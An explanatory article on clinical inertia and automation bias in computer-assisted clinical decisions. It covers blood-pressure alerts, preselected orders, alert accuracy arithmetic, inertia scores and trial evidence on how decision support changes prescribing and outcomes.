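# Clinical inertia and automation bias in computer-assisted clinical decisions

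## How software enters a clinical decision

Decision software, which the medical literature mostly calls clinical decision support, gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. The advice can be a pop-up about a drug, a pre-filled order, a risk score, a mark on an X-ray or a written answer to a question. Doctors are the usual users, but pharmacists and nurses use it too, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

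Research on clinical decision software often examines two failures. Clinical inertia is the failure to start or step up treatment when the patient needs it, and automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Inertia leaves the patient with too little treatment, whereas automation bias can lead a clinician to give unneeded treatment or withhold needed treatment, depending on what the software showed.

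*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides these programs by the source of their advice. Some apply rules written by people, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders drug B for a patient who takes drug A. Others apply a statistical model fitted to data, and it may be hard for anyone to explain why the model produced a particular piece of advice.

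### From a measurement to a treatment

Suppose a 71-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease visits her family doctor about a sore knee. A nurse measures her blood pressure and records a systolic reading (the upper of the two numbers) of 158. For her care to change, someone has to notice that the reading is high and that an earlier one was too. Someone then has to judge whether it calls for treatment, since the cuff may not fit, she may have hurried in from the car park, or she may have reacted badly to the obvious drug before. If it does, someone has to order the drug, get it to her and, if she gets worse despite taking it, call for help. Care can stall at any of these steps, and most kinds of software act on only one or two of them.

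Reminders are meant to help the doctor notice a problem. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, describe one they built for a network of 15 primary care clinics, which would fit this patient closely. When the doctor opens the chart, the program looks for laboratory values that indicate chronic kidney disease, a systolic pressure above 140 at this visit and at least one other such reading in the previous two years. If it finds them, a window opens with the reason for the alert, the relevant facts from the record and links to the guidelines.

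The same window also contains preselected orders for a drug and a routine blood test. For a patient who takes neither of the two usual classes of blood-pressure drug for kidney disease, the preselected drug is lisinopril at 5 mg, or losartan at 50 mg if the patient's record shows an allergy to lisinopril's class. The doctor can accept the advice, put it off to the next visit or override it with a reason. Accepting only moves the orders into a basket, where the doctor must sign them but can also leave them pending or cancel them. A doctor may therefore agree with the reminder and still send the patient home without a prescription.

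Preselected orders can reduce the amount of treatment as well as increase it. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, administrators added default quantities to the prescribing screen, typically enough for three, five or seven days, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*.

After noticing a problem and before ordering anything, a doctor must judge what to do, and may now consult a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* gives the example of a clinician who types a short history into a consumer chatbot to confirm that a plan is sound. Other products are made for the clinic. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe a web-based tool of that name that takes clinical questions, including the details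 of a case, and returns an answer with references. Some of the general-practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* describe using such models earlier in the judgment, to get a list of diagnoses they might not have thought of. Our patient's doctor might ask whether a reading of 158 on a single morning justifies a new drug at her age. The model can only work with what the doctor types, so if the doctor leaves out last year's high potassium result, the answer may not suit her.

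Some months later the woman goes into hospital with a fever and a cough, and the same steps repeat over hours instead of weeks. The emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray. An image reader, a program that analyses medical pictures, marks a patch in the left lung. This helps with noticing, and if the program also names a likely diagnosis, it contributes to the judgment too. The doctor decides on pneumonia and begins to order antibiotics, including clarithromycin. The patient takes simvastatin for her cholesterol, and clarithromycin can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood enough to damage muscle. Software that compares each new drug with the ones already on her list shows an interaction alert on the screen.

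Sutton and colleagues divide the delivery of medicines in a hospital into prescribing, transcribing, dispensing and administering, and they describe a hospital that computerises all four steps as a "closed loop". At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode on the medicine, and the program compares it with the patient's details and the prescription. This catches a drug that is about to be given to the wrong patient. It can't detect that a needed antibiotic was never ordered, because there is no medicine to scan.

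That night the patient breathes faster and her pulse climbs. A nurse enters the measurements, and the program computes a warning score, a number meant to show her risk of getting worse. If the score is above a set value, the program displays a prompt to call a more senior doctor or a specialist team. The nurse then has to make the call, and the doctor or team has to come.

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* groups reminders about flu shots, warnings about drug interactions and alerts about a deteriorating patient together. An interaction alert, however, concerns a treatment that somebody has just chosen, and when it has an effect, it usually stops or changes that treatment. A reminder or deterioration alert concerns an action that nobody has taken. If clinicians rely too heavily on these tools, a missing interaction alert may result in a patient getting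 a drug she should not have, while a missing reminder or deterioration alert may leave her without care she needs.

### Order entry by computer

Much of this software is built into the program clinicians use to write orders. *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (Kaushal and Bates, 2001) describes the program's basic function as accepting only typed orders in a standard, complete form, so that pharmacists don't have to guess at handwriting or missing doses. Decision software then suggests doses, checks for allergies and interactions, and prompts for "corollary orders", such as glucose checks for a patient due to receive insulin. Here too, a wrong default can cause harm by leading a doctor to an unsuitable dose.

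An order passes through several stages before anyone acts on it. Miller, Waitman and colleagues (2005) describe them in *The anatomy of decision support during inpatient care provider order entry (CPOE)*, drawing on ten years of experience with the system at Vanderbilt's teaching hospital. The clinician logs in, picks a patient, chooses a drug or test, fills in the dose, route and frequency, and collects the orders on an electronic scratchpad. She then reviews the whole set and releases it to the pharmacy and the laboratory. The system can give advice at any of these stages, and Miller and colleagues argue that the right stage depends on the advice. An allergy warning should appear as soon as the doctor chooses the drug, so that she doesn't spend two minutes on an intricate order for something the patient cannot have. A prompt to order the blood test that goes with heparin, an anticoagulant,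 should wait until the end of the session, because an earlier prompt would mostly annoy doctors who were about to order the test anyway.

Miller and colleagues also cite Oppenheim and colleagues' argument for showing the program's advice only after the doctor has written her order. Having to commit herself first discourages her from leaving the decision to the computer. The drawback is that she may have to do some of her work twice.

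The person who enters a prescription into the software may not be the one who chose the drug. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes the three cardiac wards of a London hospital, where senior doctors generally made prescribing decisions on ward rounds and junior doctors or nurse prescribers entered them. An alert on such a ward reaches someone who may know less than the senior doctor about why the drug was chosen and may have less authority to change it.

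### How the advice reaches the clinician

*Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* separates features of decision software that the prescriber opens on purpose, such as a dose calculator or a ready-made set of orders, from those that a condition in the record triggers. A chatbot on a doctor's phone is the first kind, so it cannot help with a blood pressure that nobody has noticed. But *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* also mentions tools that write the visit note from the recorded conversation and might suggest a set of orders. A doctor would see those suggestions whether or not she had a question.

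Software can give unrequested advice and still leave the clinician free to carry on. Miller and colleagues rank the forms of advice by how much they disrupt the work. The least disruptive is a line of text on the usual screen, such as the latest kidney results beside a dosing field, which the doctor can read or ignore. Links to further reading, step-by-step instructions and ready-made order sets come next. Pop-up windows are more disruptive because the clinician must respond before doing anything else, and Miller and colleagues would keep them for the most serious cases. The same medical content can appear in a pop-up or in a form that doesn't interrupt. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) made two versions of advice to give a certain drug to hospital patients with heart failure, one as a pop-up that opened at order entry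 and the other as an entry in the sidebar.

An interruption is weaker than a block, but the term "hard stop" is used for both. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only when a third party overrides the alert. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist. Samal and colleagues call their blood-pressure alert a hard stop because the doctor has to accept it, defer it or give a reason, although she can do any of these alone in a few seconds. The stricter sense is more useful because the two kinds of alert carry different risks. If a wrong alert only requires a reason, the clinician still makes the final decision and loses some time and patience,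 whereas a wrong hard stop in the strict sense can keep a patient from a drug she needs until a third party overrides it.

A hard stop is also better at preventing an action than at prompting one, because software can block a prescription but has no comparable way to make a doctor write one. It can, however, hold up other work until the doctor completes a task. In the London hospital, one alert kept the doctor from prescribing anything until she either filled in an assessment of the patient's risk of blood clots or clicked an override button and gave a reason.

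Finally, the systems differ in what the clinician sees when the software finds nothing. With interaction alerts and reminders, she sees an ordinary screen. This could mean that the program compared the new drug with everything the patient takes and found no conflict, but it could also mean that the patient's simvastatin was missing from the list, that nobody wrote a rule for this pair of drugs, or that someone switched the alert off. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* therefore recommends that designers show which events the system checks and tell users when data are missing. A warning score normally appears as a number, and a low number looks like information about the patient even when half the measurements are six hours old. A language model nearly always returns an answer, with no visible gap where it has overlooked something, so a doctor can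 find the omission only if she already has some idea of what should be there.

### How often an alert is right

Three numbers describe how well an alert separates the patients who need attention from the ones who do not. Suppose a hospital runs a warning score on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 will get seriously worse within a day. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
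|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Will get worse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Will not get worse | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse on this ward directly experiences only the positive predictive value. Although the score's sensitivity and specificity both seem good, about seven in ten alerts are for patients who are not about to get worse.

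The reason is that healthy-enough patients are so much more numerous. With *p* for the share of patients who will get worse,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to get worse, the same score would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. So a score that is useful on a ward full of very sick people can become a nuisance on a ward where fewer patients get worse, even if the program doesn't change.

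Of the 865 patients without an alert, 10 will get worse, about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all patients on the ward. A nurse would be right to worry somewhat less about patients without an alert, but its absence does not mean that any particular patient is safe. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the score classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly.

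Whoever sets the alert threshold has to trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a stricter setting flags 30 of the 50 true cases and only 38 other patients. Then 44% of alerts are correct, but the number of missed patients doubles from 10 to 20. Kaushal and Bates want warnings wherever serious harm is possible, without so many false alarms that they overwhelm the doctor, but they don't specify a threshold. According to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, many designers choose high sensitivity and accept lower specificity because wrongly dismissing a warning can have serious consequences.

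## Clinical inertia and software meant to reduce it

The woman with the reading of 158 came about her knee, and she cannot feel that her blood pressure is high. Phillips and colleagues (2001) wrote about patients like her in *Clinical inertia*. They argue that medicine has traditionally worked to relieve symptoms, but high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes often cause none, so doctors have to bring a number down to a target in someone who feels well. Clinical inertia is the failure to do this when treatment is indicated, which they describe as "recognition of the problem, but failure to act".

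How much software can help depends partly on whether the doctor recognized the problem. If the woman's doctor never saw last year's high reading, that is an oversight, and a reminder may be all the doctor needs. If the doctor saw both readings and went on to the knee anyway, that is inertia in the strict sense, and a reminder only repeats what the doctor already knows. A separate term, diagnostic inertia, refers to failing to consider that a patient with repeated high readings has hypertension at all. Most studies count doctors who missed a reading together with those who saw it and didn't act, because medical records seldom show what a doctor noticed.

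Phillips and colleagues give three causes of clinical inertia. Doctors overestimate the care they provide, and a doctor who believes most of her patients are at target has no reason to work differently. Doctors also avoid stepping up treatment for "soft" reasons, which might include a reading only a little high or a patient's promise to lose weight. Finally, neither their training nor the organisation of their practices is aimed at reaching treatment targets.

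They recommend reminders and performance feedback for everyday practice, alongside changes in medical education. Software can deliver both, but each addresses a different cause of inertia. A report showing a doctor that 45% of her patients are at target corrects her overestimate of how many are. A reminder compensates when nobody in the practice is responsible for looking for high readings, but it does little about soft reasons unless the doctor has to state them.

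A more disputable premise of the paper by Phillips and colleagues is that an abnormal blood pressure, cholesterol or glucose value is generally enough to justify treatment without further tests. The amount of inertia depends a good deal on how often that is true.

### Turning inertia into a number

Okonofua, Simpson and colleagues (2006), in *Therapeutic Inertia Is an Impediment to Achieving the Healthy People 2010 Blood Pressure Control Goals*, proposed a score that needs nothing more than a list of visits. Let *v* be the number of visits, *h* the number at which blood pressure was too high, and *c* the number at which the doctor changed the treatment. Then

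inertia = *h*/*v* − *c*/*v* = (*h* − *c*)/*v*.

Take a man who sees his doctor five times in a year, with a target of less than 140 (the readings are invented):

| Visit | Systolic pressure | Treatment changed? |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 158 | No |
| 2 | 152 | Yes |
| 3 | 149 | No |
| 4 | 150 | Yes |
| 5 | 134 | No |

His pressure was high at four of five visits and his doctor changed the treatment at two of those four, so the score is (4 − 2)/5, or 40%. A common alternative divides only by the visits with high pressure, which gives (4 − 2)/4, or 50%.

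The two formulas can differ by much more than this. If another patient comes ten times, has one high reading, and the doctor does nothing about it, Okonofua's score is 10% and the alternative is 100%. A clinic that sees its well-controlled patients often will therefore look better on Okonofua's score, even if its doctors never respond to a high reading. This is why a published rate of inertia means little without its denominator. Okonofua's score also subtracts any change of treatment, including one made at a visit where the pressure was normal. If a doctor ignores a high reading in March, then swaps a drug in June because it makes the patient cough, the two visits cancel out even if the June pressure is normal.

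Okonofua and colleagues count clinical inertia whenever the record shows an abnormal value and no new or increased medication. They don't consider whether the doctor recognized the problem, which is part of Phillips and colleagues' definition, or whether treatment was indicated. *Clinical Inertia and Outpatient Medical Errors* sets a somewhat stricter test that a computer can also run on routine data. The patient must miss a major evidence-based goal and not receive an appropriate increase in drug treatment within a defined period. The time limit allows a doctor to wait for a second reading. The measured rate depends on the choice of goal, which drugs count and how long the period is.

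### When doing nothing is right

Suppose the man with five visits had run from the bus to the first one, and the doctor asked him to measure his blood pressure at home for two weeks. Suppose also that at the third visit he had been taking his new drug for only six days. Few doctors would have changed his treatment at either visit. By Phillips's definition there was no inertia, since nothing further was indicated yet, but Okonofua's score is still 40%.

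Other cases are less clear. An 86-year-old woman takes three blood pressure drugs and has a systolic reading of 152. If her doctor explained what a fourth drug might do for her and she declined it because the third had made her dizzy, the doctor has not failed to act. But if the doctor assumed that a woman of her age would not want another tablet and never offered it, the doctor used her age as a soft reason not to intensify treatment. In both cases, the record would show a high reading and no new prescription.

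A doctor who thinks a high blood pressure reading is a fluke may well be right, because many people's pressure rises in a clinic. She can check by measuring again ten minutes later. If she doesn't, and has the same thought at the next three visits, she is no longer making a judgement about a single reading. Waiting for home readings is also good practice at first, but if they haven't arrived after six months and nobody has asked for them, the patient has gone untreated all that time.

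These cases are common in practice. Doctors who dismissed the kidney disease alert designed by Samal and colleagues typed 98 comments into it. Some wrote that the patient's home blood pressure readings were excellent or that the patient had "white coat syndrome", meaning blood pressure that rises around doctors. One considered any reading under 160 acceptable in an elderly patient. Others reported that the patient refused, that a kidney specialist was in charge, or that the recommended type of drug had once caused angioedema, a dangerous swelling. Software that counts every high reading without a new prescription as inertia would include all of these visits.

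The main objection to the published rates is that much of what researchers record as inertia may be sound but undocumented judgement. Alexander Turchin, who studied blood pressure treatment in people with diabetes, accepts part of this objection. He told Patient Care Online that a doctor can have valid reasons for not stepping up treatment at a given visit. For example, she may not be the patient's regular doctor, or the patient's pressure may have a history of settling by the next visit. He still concluded that most people with diabetes and raised blood pressure do not have their treatment stepped up appropriately. In his data, men were also 15% more likely than women to have their treatment stepped up. Good clinical reasons might explain some of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

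To separate justified inaction from true inertia, a measure would first need a blood pressure reading confirmed by a second measurement, taken at the visit or at home. It would also need to show whether the doctor offered treatment, how the patient responded, whether the patient was taking the drugs already prescribed, and which doctor was responsible for managing the blood pressure. Recorded reasons for not acting would help, but a doctor can enter "will recheck" just to close a window. The best check on a reason is what happened afterwards. The doctor was right to wait if the repeat reading was normal, but if it was high and again nobody acted, that doctor or a colleague was wrong to wait.

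### How common inertia is

The most useful recent figures come from the comparison group of a trial reported in *Learning implementation of a guideline based decision support system* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 94 primary care practices in Chinese cities to use decision software for hypertension or to carry on as usual. Both groups used the same electronic record, and an algorithm compared each prescription with criteria based on the national guideline. In the practices without the software, doctors gave appropriate treatment at 62.2% of visits between 2019 and 2022. The share was only 42.5% among patients whose systolic pressure was 140 or more when they joined the trial.

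The other 57.5% of those patients' visits were not necessarily all affected by inertia. The algorithm also marked a visit as inappropriate if the doctor prescribed a drug that the patient should not have, or failed to switch to one that the guideline preferred. Some patients who had started with high pressure would also have had normal readings by later visits. On the other hand, the doctors in the comparison group knew what the trial was about and may have prescribed with more care than usual.

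Data from Song and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how much of the inaction was justified. They counted treatment as acceptable if the doctor had not stepped it up but had recorded either home readings within the acceptable range or a possible side effect (fainting, an injurious fall, low blood pressure or a slow pulse). In the usual-care practices, 10,540 visits lacked appropriate treatment, and 2,294 of these, or 22%, had such a reason. The true share is probably higher, since a patient's refusal did not count and busy doctors don't record everything, but it would have to be more than double that figure before sound judgement explained most of the gap.

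Doctors are also more likely to step up treatment when the reading is higher. In older American clinic records, they did so several times as often at systolic pressures of 180 or more as at pressures in the 140s. This pattern fits good judgement, because a patient at 145 has less to gain from another drug and the reading is more likely to be temporary. But it also fits clinical inertia, because weak reasons for leaving treatment unchanged are easiest to find when a reading is just above the target.

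### An alert with the orders already filled in

Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, tested the kidney disease alert in a randomised trial. They matched primary care clinicians in pairs and randomly gave one of each pair the alert. The trial included 174 clinicians or small teams and 2,026 patients. The patients' average age was 75 and their mean systolic blood pressure was 154 mmHg. About 85% already took blood pressure medication. For a patient on a low dose of lisinopril, the alert preselected an order for the next dose up.

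The clinicians in the alert group also received an email asking them to pledge to follow the recommendations or explain why they did not. In the comparison group, the program picked out patients by the same rule but displayed nothing, so the researchers could track the same kind of patient in both groups.

The alert changed what doctors ordered. At the visit where it appeared, 24.8% of patients received an order for one of the recommended types of drug, against 10.0% in the comparison group. The figures for any recommended action, including the blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist, were 49.9% and 34.6%. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.6 mmHg in the alert group and by 11.7 mmHg in the comparison group. Pressure was below 140/90 in 50.4% of the alert group and 47.1% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

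Samal and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could account for a large part of the fall in both groups, including the fall of 11.7 in the group without the alert. A patient whose blood pressure is usually around 145 would enter the trial on a day when it is 158, but not on a day when it is 138. After a reading of 158, the next will probably be nearer to 145, whatever the doctor does. Without a comparison group, someone might have credited the alert with the whole fall of 14.6, although it contributed about 3.

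The same figures give some support to doctors who distrust a high reading. Nearly half of the comparison patients had blood pressure below 140/90 six months later, although only one in ten had received an order for a recommended drug at the first visit. Some surely got treatment later or a different type of drug, but for a fair number, measuring again before prescribing must have been the right decision.

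The better average pressure is consistent with the similar control rates. The two groups ended with mean systolic pressures of 139.5 and 142.1, and individual patients varied around those means with a standard deviation of almost 20. If the readings followed a bell curve, the difference between the means would put only about five more patients in every hundred below 140. The trial could not reliably detect so small a difference, because its estimate of the control rate in each group was uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the alert failed to bring more patients under control.

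Samal and colleagues also acknowledge uncertainty about why the alert helped. It told doctors that the patient had kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, recommended a drug and filled in the order. The doctors without the alert received neither the diagnoses nor the recommendation. The benefit may therefore have come from telling doctors about a problem they had missed. In that case, the alert may have done little about inertia in the strict sense, which requires that the doctor recognized the problem and still did not act. To find out, researchers would have to tell the comparison doctors the diagnoses and withhold only the recommendations.

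#### What doctors did with the preselected orders

The 2025 analysis by Samal and colleagues tracked what doctors clicked in the alert window. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it to the next visit 14.6% of the time. Their most common reasons for overriding it were that they would repeat the measurement (22.7% of all alerts), review the chart (15.1%) or talk to the patient (14.4%).

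Doctors signed few of the alert's preselected orders. They moved the blood test into the basket in 28.2% of alerts and signed it in about a third of those cases, so roughly one alert in eleven led directly to a signed test. Of the drug orders they moved into the basket, they signed 33% of those for a new drug of lisinopril's class but only 12% of those for a higher dose of a drug the patient already took. Nobody signed an order for the specialist consultation, which the alert offered but did not preselect.

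Patients of doctors who saw the alert were more likely to get the recommended care, even though the alert would seem a failure if judged by these clicks. The most likely explanation, which Samal and colleagues also suggest, is that many doctors closed the window and later wrote the order in their usual way. The alert opened with the chart, so doctors often saw it before they had spoken to the patient. "Never met him yet," one doctor typed. A doctor might override such an alert to measure the blood pressure again, find it high and prescribe the drug. The alert's designers hoped for this result, but the software still records an override. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of whether an alert works, although many overrides do come from doctors who have stopped reading alerts.

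Doctors who chose "remind me next visit" did not have to give a reason, and in 18 of 182 cases they deferred the alert again at the next visit, sometimes over several visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have found the information useful but lacked the time to act on it. They also suggest that doctors may have used the button to avoid giving a reason. The trial took place in 2021 and early 2022, when many patients were returning to the clinic after the pandemic with other things to discuss.

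Preselection works by making it easier to order a drug than to leave it out, which also makes it easier to order one by accident. Within a year, doctors cancelled eight of the drug orders, giving "error" as the reason, and in four of these cases the patient had noticed the mistake. One patient wrote that losartan 50 mg, which they had never taken, was on their medication list. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and that the order probably dated from the last visit. A doctor had accepted and then signed each of these orders. Four is a small number, but it includes only the mistakes that patients reported.

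### Two trials in China

In the practices that used Song and colleagues' software, doctors had to click an icon before prescribing. The program then recommended a drug class and dose based on the patient's blood pressure, current drugs, other illnesses and past side effects. If the doctor prescribed something else, a pop-up asked her to reconsider, and if she still declined, the program recorded her reasons. The trial enrolled 12,137 patients and followed them for about a year. The researchers excluded people with heart or kidney disease because they thought automatic advice was too risky for them.

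Doctors with the software gave appropriate treatment at 77.8% of visits, compared with 62.2% without it. The software added about 23 percentage points among practices in the lowest third for appropriate treatment before the trial, and about 8 among those in the highest third. In one city, Jining, doctors gave appropriate treatment at 43.6% of visits under usual care and 83.8% with the software.

Part of this gain was almost guaranteed, because the software's advice and the algorithm that scored the prescriptions both drew on the same national guideline. A doctor who followed the advice would nearly always score well. Blood pressure is a more independent test, and it improved much less. Systolic pressure fell by 1.6 mmHg more with the software than without it. At the end, 69.0% of patients in the software practices and 64.6% in the others had pressure below 140/90, a difference that could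 be due to chance. Strokes, heart attacks and cardiac deaths were too rare in both groups to compare.

Song and colleagues also found that fewer patients took their drugs well in the software practices (58.6%) than under usual care (73.8%). The software improved blood pressure control only among patients who took their drugs well. Patients may have found it harder to keep up with more frequent changes of treatment, but the trial was not designed to test this. The blood pressure finding also needs some caution, because the researchers grouped patients by how well they took their drugs after the practices were randomised, and the software itself may have affected this.

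Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, found no benefit from decision software. According to HealthDay (2026), their trial covered 3,390 patients at 30 primary care centres. Kidney specialists trained the doctors in both groups, and half of the centres were also to have decision software in their electronic records. Over six months in 2023, the share of patients whose kidney disease was properly diagnosed rose by 21.4 percentage points with the software and by 27.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Cholesterol control and the use of two kinds of kidney-protecting drugs rose in parallel in the two groups. Blood pressure and long-term blood sugar did not improve.

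Zheng and colleagues compared software plus training with training alone, so their result is weaker evidence against decision software than it sounds. Doctors in both groups improved a great deal, and a program has less to add when a specialist has just taught the doctor to look for the same things. This fits Phillips's third cause of clinical inertia, a lack of training and organisation aimed at meeting targets. But the study had no group that received neither software nor training, so the training may not have caused the improvement. Zheng and colleagues conclude that education and policy support should come first where care starts out poor, and that software should add changing feedback and interruptive alerts. The recommendation suggests that their own software interrupted doctors less than the software Samal and colleagues tested.

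*Effect of 2 Clinical Decision Support Strategies on Chronic Kidney Disease Outcomes* (Carroll, Pulver and colleagues, 2018), an earlier trial of 6,699 patients in 30 American practices, compared decision software alone with the software plus practice facilitation, in which someone helps a clinic's staff to reorganise their work. Kidney function declined more slowly in the practices that had both. Slower decline is a more important outcome than a changed prescription, but both groups had the software, so the difference is evidence for the facilitation and not for the software.

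### The average effect

Single trials vary too much to show how well prompts work in general. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, with about 1.2 million patients, of on-screen advice that doctors received while caring for the patient. On average, the software increased the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, and by 4.4 points for prescribing alone. In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients got the recommended care. The software would raise this to about 45%, leaving more than half of patients without it.

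Thirty of the trials also reported whether patients reached a clinical target or avoided an event such as bleeding or a return to hospital, and the median improvement in these outcomes was 0.3 percentage points. In the trials that measured blood pressure, diastolic pressure (the lower number) fell by a median of 1.0 mmHg and systolic pressure rose by a median of 1.0 mmHg. The fall in systolic pressure that Samal and colleagues reported was therefore unusually good for this kind of software.

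Results varied widely around this average. In the best quarter of trials, recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues found that improvements were 4.8 points larger when doctors had to acknowledge the advice and give a reason for not following it, and 4.4 points larger when they could carry out the recommendation from within the alert. Software was also better at prompting care that patients were missing than at discouraging care they did not need. Samal and colleagues' alert had all these features, which may help explain why it raised drug orders by almost 15 points, although the pledge by email may also have contributed.

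These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because nobody randomly assigned features to programs, and hospitals that build a way to order from the alert may differ in other respects. When Kwan and colleagues analysed several features together, the ones still associated with larger improvements were characteristics of the setting. Improvements were 13.6 points larger in trials in children's care and 3.2 points larger in trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care. The second finding is consistent with the larger gains Song and colleagues found in weaker practices. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so a hospital can't predict from this evidence whether its own alert will add 2 points or 30.

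### Why prompts change orders more than outcomes

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between software's effect on orders and its effect on outcomes. Suppose software raises the share of patients who receive a blood-pressure drug from 39% to 45%, which is roughly the average effect, and suppose for illustration that the drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 mmHg in everyone who gets it. Six more patients in every hundred have their pressure lowered by 10 mmHg, and the software changes nothing for the other 94. The average for the whole group falls by 0.6 mmHg, which is too little for most trials to detect, although the effect could be worthwhile for the six patients.

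Some of those six will not benefit either, because the patient still has to collect the drug, take it every day and tolerate it. The poorer adherence in the software practices in Song and colleagues' trial shows how much benefit can be lost at this stage. The software influenced the doctor's choice of drug but did not help patients who had stopped taking their tablets. Some of the changes it recommended could not have lowered blood pressure much anyway. Switching a patient with diabetes and well-controlled pressure to a drug that the guideline prefers counts as appropriate treatment, but the benefit would come years later, if at all. About two thirds of the patients in the trial started with pressure below 140/90, which left little room for improvement.

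Patients in the comparison group also catch up, because their doctors see a high blood pressure reading at the next visit or the one after and act on it then. If a prompt brings treatment forward by two months, a trial that counts orders on the day of the alert will show a large effect, and one that measures blood pressure six months later will show a smaller one. The earlier treatment may still help the patient, but a single reading at the end of the trial does not capture that benefit.

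A small average effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Samal and colleagues note that lowering blood pressure by more than 2 mmHg across a population is associated with meaningfully fewer strokes and heart attacks, although their own result would make no noticeable difference to an individual patient. The difference with their alert was about 3 mmHg, which is above that threshold, while the difference with Song and colleagues' software was 1.6 mmHg, which is below it. Kwan and colleagues consider a few more vaccinations per hundred patients worth an alert because vaccination clearly prevents disease, but they say the same increase may not justify another interruption when the recommended action is only loosely connected to the patient's health. They expect this limit to hold for machine-learning tools that reach the doctor as alerts.

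Kwan and colleagues also blame the way hospitals choose software. An alert is easy to install, so administrators use one before they have worked out why doctors are not acting. Their example is a pop-up that reminds a doctor of the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The doctor may already know those uses but prescribe the drug anyway because she is afraid that a very sick patient will get worse overnight. The pop-up does not address that fear. The cause also matters in treating high blood pressure. A reminder can help a doctor who has not seen the earlier readings, and a preselected order can help one who is short of time. If the patient is not taking her tablets, the doctor needs to find that out before accepting an alert's proposal to double the dose.

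## Automation bias: what it is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use a computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). The idea came from research on pilots, and two psychologists, Mosier and Skitka, gave it this definition, now the usual one, in 1996. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one can spare a doctor the work of looking up information, thinking about it, or both. For example, a doctor might double a dose because an alert proposes it, without asking whether the patient takes the tablets.

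Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the software did not point it out. In a commission error, she follows advice that is wrong. The names are easy to misread, because an omission error need not mean that anyone left out a treatment. Either error can leave a patient with too much treatment or too little:

| | Patient gets a treatment she should not have | Patient goes without a treatment she needs |
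|---|---|---|
| Omission error | No interaction alert appears, and the doctor prescribes two drugs that clash | No reminder appears, and nobody notices a high blood pressure |
| Commission error | The computer misreads a heart tracing, and the doctor starts a needless drug | A false alert appears, and the doctor withholds a safe drug |

Some later definitions are narrower. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This definition doesn't cover a doctor who never looked for contradictory information, so it leaves out many omission errors.

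### Complacency, anchoring and warranted reliance

Automation bias can cause errors even when the user is paying attention. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published by PSQH, describes a nurse who went to an automated dispensing cabinet for Dilantin 300 mg, an epilepsy drug. The screen showed long-acting diltiazem 300 mg, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen didn't match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was right. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

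Automation complacency is a failure to monitor equipment that one expects to work. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* associates it with usually reliable systems, multitasking and the end of a shift. The nurse at the cabinet was paying attention, so complacency does not describe that error well. Omission errors are harder to classify, because a doctor who misses an unflagged problem may have relied on the absence of an alert or may not have been looking. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, regards commission errors as the clearer evidence of automation bias.

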